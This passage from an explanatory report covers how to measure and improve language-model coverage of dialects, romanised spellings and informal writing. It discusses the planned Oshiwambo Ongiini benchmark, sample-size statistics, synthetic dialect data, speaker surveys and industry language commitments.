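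The estimate also assumes that nobody checks the labels, but the organisation's medical staff currently answer the messages. Stanford University's *Strengthening Maternal and Infant Care through GenAI Mobile Messaging* describes a comparable service run by the non-profit Noora Health, where 20 people handle about 10,000 messages a day in eight languages. That is about 500 messages per person each day, which explains the interest in automation and suggests that tired staff make mistakes. A fair estimate of harm would compare the model's errors with those made by staff alone, or by staff and the model working together. The 2 million figure is best read as a rough projection of errors under full automation, most of which would be routine questions wrongly labelled too vague.

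Measured effects on health are much scarcer, but those available are positive. According to Stanford, a randomised trial of Noora Health's programme found better maternal and newborn health practices six weeks after birth. The trial tested the whole programme, so it can't show what automatic triage would add. Penn State reports that a tool its researchers built with the non-profit Jacaranda Health gave mothers in Kenya faster access to care and improved their health. The tool flags text messages that may describe danger, and many of the messages it handles mix languages. The university is describing its own researchers' work, but its report suggests that an imperfect system can still help people who write informally.

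None of these health studies measured whether people who write in Latin letters, dialect or mixed language were harmed more than those who use the standard written form. To find out, researchers would have to follow both groups after they sent their messages and compare how soon urgent cases reached a doctor.

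## How to test coverage, and what helps to close the gap

To test coverage, an evaluator first estimates how much people write in each variety. Speakers then write test items in those varieties, including some pairs with the same content in two varieties. The evaluator reports a result for each variety before calculating an overall score weighted by usage.

### Finding out what people write

The most direct evidence is a random sample of messages from users who have agreed to share them. If speakers labelled 400 such messages by variety, the estimated share of each variety would usually be within 5 percentage points of its true share on that service. But the sample would leave out people who had given up on the service or switched to English.

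A survey can reach people who are missing from a collection of messages. Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?*, questioned 327 speakers of German dialects and related regional languages. Two thirds write their dialect, even if rarely, and 57% use it in text messages, 26% in letters or emails and 19% in social media posts. These are shares of people, so someone who sends fifty dialect messages a day counts the same as someone who sends one a month. The researchers recruited partly through dialect societies, which probably attracted enthusiasts. An evaluator could use a survey to find out who is missing from the collected messages, then use the messages to measure how much each group writes.

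### The planned Ongiini benchmark

*The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (Küpers, 2026) is a concept paper with a detailed design for a translation test in a small language, Oshiwambo. The test is due at the end of 2026, so there are no results yet. It will cover Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, two of the language's eight mutually intelligible dialects. Over a million people in northern Namibia and southern Angola speak Oshiwambo, but Küpers found no published translation benchmark for it, and Google Translate, DeepL and Microsoft Translator don't offer it. Leading chatbots produce plausible Oshiwambo, but nobody has measured its quality. In a handful of informal trials, Meta's Muse Spark seemed noticeably better than the others, though Meta has not said that it trained the model on Oshiwambo.

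The benchmark will have 600 English items from four sources, which two Namibian translators will put into both dialects.

| Source of the English items | Number |
|---|---|
| Written to test particular difficulties, such as negation or respectful forms of address | 210 |
| Paraphrased from messages to a WhatsApp assistant in Namibia | 180 |
| Phrasebook-style sentences | 150 |
| Government, health, education, legal and news style | 60 |

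About 38% of the items will be conversational, down from 47% in an internal trial version, to make room for other registers. This change is sensible for finding weaknesses, but a plain average over the items won't reflect users' experience. Küpers plans to publish scores for each type of text, so anyone who knows how much each type is used can reweight them.

The paper says that the WhatsApp items reflect what Namibian users really ask, but this can only be true of their topics, because the team rewrites each message in clean English before translation. This removes the original spelling and mixture of languages. Thirty items will test English loanwords, but none will contain users' own spelling. The benchmark also covers only Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, because the other six dialects have no standardised written form. It should show how well systems translate the two standards, but it won't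 fully test coverage for Oshiwambo speakers.

One way to add everyday language to a benchmark would be to give speakers a situation, such as asking when a clinic opens, and have them write the message they would send to a friend. A second speaker could then rewrite the message in the standard variety to make a paired item. Half the pairs should start from the standard version instead, so that awkward rewriting doesn't always affect the standard side.

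Items written this way also avoid the flaws of translated tests and can cover local concerns. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) points out that a Western health test translated for India may miss the questions Indians have about tuberculosis, which is far more common there. The paper describes Samiksha, a test suite whose developers worked with Indian community health workers to learn what terms people use and how long they like answers to be.

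### How many items each variety needs

Small groups of items give very uncertain results. If a model gets a share p of n items right, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the range in which its true accuracy probably lies, is as follows, with z = 1.96:

interval = [ p + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For 42 correct answers out of 50, this gives a range of about 71% to 92%. At that accuracy, narrowing the range to 5 points either side takes about 210 items, and narrowing it to 3 points takes about 570. Testing ten varieties this precisely would take thousands of items, all written and checked by speakers.

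The table shows how an evaluator might report an invented test.

| Variety | Usage share | Correct | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 30% | 45 of 50 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| Informal, standard script | 50% | 42 of 50 | 84% | 71% to 92% |
| Romanised | 20% | 33 of 50 | 66% | 52% to 78% |
| Weighted by usage | 100% | | 82% | 76% to 88% |

The 6-point gap between the first two varieties could easily be due to chance, since the true difference could be anywhere from 19 points in favour of formal text to 7 points in favour of informal text. The 18-point gap between the two kinds of informal text is probably real, but it could be as small as 1 point or as large as 35. Many reported gaps, including some in the Iraqi benchmark and the eye-hospital study, come from samples no bigger than these.

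Paired items make a small sample more informative because they remove differences in content. Suppose a model gets 42 of 50 questions right in the standard and 36 of the same 50 in dialect, a gap of 12 points. If six answers changed from right to wrong and none changed the other way, a split that lopsided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If ten changed from right to wrong and four from wrong to right, the gap would be the same, but one at least that large would occur by chance about 18% of the time. Evaluators therefore need to publish how many answers changed in each direction as well as the two totals.

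An evaluator should also report the score of the worst-served group, but the lowest of several noisy scores tends to understate that group's true accuracy. If a model were 84% accurate in each of a language's ten varieties, and each variety were tested on 50 items, the lowest score would average about 76%. Testing the lowest-scoring variety on new items would show whether the model really is worse at it.

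Küpers faces the same problem. The main Ongiini score will come from 180 items that developers promise not to look at while building their systems, with only about nine items for each of the eleven difficulties. If a system translated seven of nine well, the interval would run from 45% to 94%, so the paper sensibly treats the results for each difficulty as clues rather than rankings.

The main score will be chrF++, which isn't a share of correct answers, so the Wilson formula doesn't apply. Küpers plans to use a paired bootstrap instead. A program repeatedly draws 180 items at random from the set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between two systems' scores each time. The spread of the results shows how much the difference depends on which items are in the test. On sets of this size, differences below about 3 points often can't be distinguished from chance.

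### Real and artificial dialect text

Text written by speakers is the best test material, but it can still differ from what most speakers write. The Piedmontese volunteers, for instance, were mostly in their twenties. Translators may also stay close to the standard language. *DialUp!* (Bafna, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a program that measures how dialectal an Arabic sentence is gave average scores of 28% to the dialect sentences in FLORES and 59% to sentences in the same dialects from MADAR, another collection. Subject matter may account for part of the difference, since encyclopedia topics need more standard vocabulary. Either way, a model could do well on the FLORES dialect sets without understanding much dialect.

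Rules can produce large amounts of dialect text with little effort, and the evaluator knows exactly what they changed. But they may apply a feature far more often than any speaker would, or combine features that nobody uses together, which can make the text too strange. They also leave the topic and most of the vocabulary unchanged, which may make the test too easy.

Text from a language model usually reads more smoothly, but it can contain errors that the model learned from artificial dialect. *DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) used rules to convert standard answers into three varieties of English, then trained models on the results. One model, asked about people who are always late, wrote *I am understanding that being late can be frustrating*, which has a recognisable feature of Indian English. It also wrote *valuded* for "valued", which looks like a plain mistake. A test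 written by a model might also favour that model or related ones, since its wording would resemble their own.

Artificial text is more useful for training than for testing, because odd sentences do little harm in training if the model improves on real ones. Evaluators can still use it to test the effect of one feature, such as a single spelling change, as long as speakers check samples and the evaluators don't present the score as accuracy on the dialect.

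### Who decides what counts as correct

Speakers often disagree about spelling, and some don't want a standard. In Blaschke and colleagues' survey, 65% of respondents opposed a standard spelling for their dialect and 59% opposed spellcheckers. Several said they wanted their writing to show exactly how people speak where they live. Speakers of Low German, which has several spelling systems, were more in favour of a standard than other respondents from Germany and Austria.

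When a benchmark has only one reference translation, its scores unintentionally favour that translator's side in such disputes. In the Ongiini test, both translators will translate the same 30 items into each dialect, and Küpers will publish both versions without calling either one correct. Comparing the two versions will also help readers interpret systems' scores. If the two versions scored only 60 against each other, a system that scored 60 might already be translating about as well as a person. The remaining 570 items will have one reference each at first, so a system can still lose points on them for a valid alternative. Other speakers will be able to submit more versions.

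Five to ten people per dialect will also rate translations of 50 items without knowing which system produced each one. These raters come mostly from about 40 volunteers who already support the project. Küpers acknowledges this bias and plans to publish the raters' regions and ages, and to add outside academics where possible.

Using a language model as a judge is cheaper, but its ratings need checking in each language. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry brief on testing for dangerous capabilities, cites a multinational safety test in ten languages. Automatic judges disagreed noticeably with human experts in several of them, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. The brief recommends reporting how much the raters disagreed and breaking down results by language, and by dialect or script where relevant.

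### Privacy and leaked test items

The most realistic test items are real messages, which evaluators usually can't publish. The Ongiini team protects people well by removing names, addresses and phone numbers before any person reads a message, publishing only paraphrases, and using at most three items per user.

Consent is less clear. Users have accepted a privacy policy that allows the project to use non-attributable information to improve the assistant, but some may not expect this to include a public benchmark that other companies can use. Asking users separately to donate a message, or to write one for the benchmark, would make consent clearer and could preserve their spelling.

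Published test items may end up in training data. Küpers will publish the 180 reserved items along with the rest, relying on developers' good faith, and expects some model to be trained on them eventually. The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping some items private and replacing items regularly. But private items are harder for outsiders to check, and the audit of Icelandic tests found hundreds of flaws only because the auditors could read the items. A compromise would be to publish each set when a new one replaces it, but this means paying speakers for new items every time, which is hard for a language with few translators.

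### Adapting models to dialects and dialects to models

Some remedies, such as sending uncertain romanised messages to a second prompt, need no further training. Bafna and colleagues tested one method that trains the model and another that changes its input. Both methods rely on the similarity between a dialect and a better-resourced relative, such as Sicilian and Italian.

The first method adapts the model to dialects. A program takes 100,000 sentences in the better-resourced language, each with an English translation, and alters the original sentences in ways that resemble real dialect differences. It replaces sounds with similar ones and changes word endings and function words, such as "the", "of" and "with". *Paul accetta con riluttanza* ("Paul reluctantly accepts") becomes *Paul acceddu gen riluttanza*, which isn't from a real dialect. The program creates many artificial dialects, some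 closer to the original language than others. The model then learns to translate them all into English, which should prepare it for real dialects it has never seen.

The second method adapts the dialect to the model. Before translation, a program looks up dialect words and replaces them with standard ones. In the Sicilian phrase *ntâ cademia svidisi*, for example, it replaces *ntâ* with the Italian *nella* ("in the"). One model left the original phrase untranslated but translated the modified version as "at the Swedish Academy".

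The researchers tested both methods by translating 49 languages and dialects into English with M2M-100, an older translation model, and Aya-23, a multilingual chatbot model. The table shows average BLEU scores for varieties that started below 25. Each cell gives the M2M-100 score first, then the Aya-23 score.

| Family (better-resourced language) | Starting score | Training on artificial dialects | Replacing function words | Both |
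|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance (Italian) | 9.6 / 17.1 | +9.1 / +7.7 | +8.0 / +4.7 | +14.1 / +9.8 |
| Indic (Hindi) | 12.6 / 20.4 | +5.4 / +2.7 | +12.0 / +5.6 | +13.0 / +6.0 |
| Creole (Haitian) | 5.9 / 7.3 | +2.7 / +3.5 | +3.7 / −3.3 | +4.6 / +2.8 |
| Turkic (Turkish) | 5.0 / 7.9 | +1.6 / +3.2 | +1.0 / +0.3 | +2.3 / +3.1 |
| Austronesian (Indonesian) | 10.8 / 7.6 | +1.3 / +2.2 | −0.1 / +2.4 | +1.1 / +3.8 |
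| Arabic (Standard Arabic) | 20.2 / 23.5 | +0.9 / +0.1 | +0.8 / −1.8 | +1.3 / −0.8 |

Training on artificial dialects helped in every language family. Extra training on unaltered sentences raised the average by only 0.4 points for M2M-100 and 0.1 for Aya-23, so most of the gain came from the alterations. Replacing words was riskier, since it helped Indic varieties a lot but made translations worse in languages the models already handled well, such as French and Spanish. Replacing other creoles' words with Haitian ones lowered Aya-23's score, probably because it already translated Haitian badly.

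Arabic gained least. The researchers suggest that Arabic writing often doesn't show differences in pronunciation, so the written dialects differ mostly in vocabulary, grammar and register, which the method imitates less well. The FLORES dialect sentences were also so close to Standard Arabic that there was little to gain.

The tests for all families except the creoles used FLORES, which has few sentences like everyday messages. The word lists for those families also came partly from FLORES, so replacing words may help less with other text. Some translations were unusable even after large gains. Neither method teaches a model to write in dialect.

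### Understanding dialect and writing it

Painter and colleagues studied which stages of training affect understanding and which affect writing. They worked with Australian, Indian and Northern British English, which have much more text available than most dialects of small languages. They took three small open models and trained them further on about 20 million tokens from 18 national varieties of English, then on example answers, and finally with rewards or preferences for dialect wording.

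The first two stages accounted for most of the change in benchmark scores. On a set of language tasks rewritten in African American English, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 56.1% to 50.3% after the extra text, then rose to 65.6% after the example answers. The last stage left it between 64.8% and 66.2%, depending on the method. Exceptions included a fall from 45.6% to 30.7% for Llama 3.1 8B on a reasoning test.

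The last stage did change how the models wrote. Native or near-native speakers compared answers from versions of Llama trained for one variety with answers from versions trained on all three. Excluding ties, they judged the single-variety version more dialectal in 71% of comparisons for Indian English and 85% for Northern British, but only 34% for Australian. Benchmark scores alone would not have shown these differences.

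A model can also use more dialect features without sounding more dialectal. One training method, GRPO, rewarded answers mainly for containing features from a list of dialect grammar and vocabulary. Its answers contained the most listed features, but judges found them the least dialectal of three methods. Speakers of Indian and Northern British English most often chose DPO, which learns from pairs of dialect and standard answers. It got about half the votes for each dialect. For Australian English, the top method got 36%, hardly more than the third expected by chance. Each result rests on 50 judgements by two people, so the ranking is tentative.

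Small languages would have trouble copying this approach, because most have neither a comparable collection of text nor a list of dialect features.

### What speakers want

Some speakers don't want a system to imitate their dialect. Blaschke and colleagues asked which tools people would find useful:

| Tool | In favour |
|---|---|
| Voice assistant that understands dialect | 71% |
| Voice assistant that replies in dialect | 48% |
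| Transcription of dialect speech into Standard German | 61% |
| Transcription of dialect speech into written dialect | 58% |
| Chatbot that understands dialect | 52% |
| Chatbot that replies in dialect | 34% |

Several people worried that a system would get their dialect wrong. Swiss respondents were especially keen on assistants that understand dialect (87%), and Low German speakers were more interested than most in chatbots that reply in dialect.

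About a third of respondents worked to preserve their dialect, but leaving them out hardly changed the order of preference. The survey dates from autumn 2023, before many people had used chatbots much, and most German dialect speakers also know Standard German. People who can't comfortably read the standard language might care more about replies in their own variety. Blaschke and colleagues cite a small survey of creole speakers in which those fluent in the local prestige language were less interested in technology for creoles.

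Developers could let users choose which variety of the language they get replies in, as Painter and colleagues also argue. Evaluators could score understanding and writing separately, and count a reply in the standard variety as a failure only if the user wanted dialect.

### Two public commitments

On 19 February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and the Indian developer Sarvam AI announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. According to *India's AI Trajectory* (2026), by the consultancy The Asia Group, they voluntarily pledged to publish anonymised statistics on how people use AI before the next summit, which Switzerland will host in 2027, and to improve how they test AI across languages and cultures. The summary gives no deadline for the second pledge. The companies are expected to report progress through the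 Hiroshima AI Process, an existing international reporting scheme.

Usage statistics could help evaluators estimate the mix of dialects, scripts and registers that people use, but only if companies break the statistics down that way. They are unlikely to do so given the stated purpose of the first pledge, which the Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* describes as a source of evidence on jobs, skills and productivity.

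Bhatia and colleagues call the pledge on languages a major step forward but worry that companies could treat it as a formality. They want companies to publish detailed results and let independent researchers run their own tests. Without these steps, a company could meet the pledge by running another translated exam in the standard language.

The second commitment dates from September 2026 and has 60 signatories, according to *Five-year goal to help 3bn people use AI in their own language* (Gibson, 2026). They include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation, UNICEF, the World Bank and Masakhane, a network of African language researchers. The commitment's text, the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, sets a goal that an estimated 3.4 billion people will be able to use AI "in their own language and voice" within five years. In the first year, the partners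 intend to speed up work on open language data, benchmarks, usable tools and safe access.

The text doesn't assign individual signatories specific tasks, budgets or deadlines, and it sets no penalty for falling short. It says that AI should work well enough for speakers to do what matters to them, which is close to the idea of coverage. But it doesn't define "well enough" with a threshold or mention dialects or informal spelling. The partners promise to report on progress as they reach milestones, so the result will depend heavily on the benchmarks they choose.
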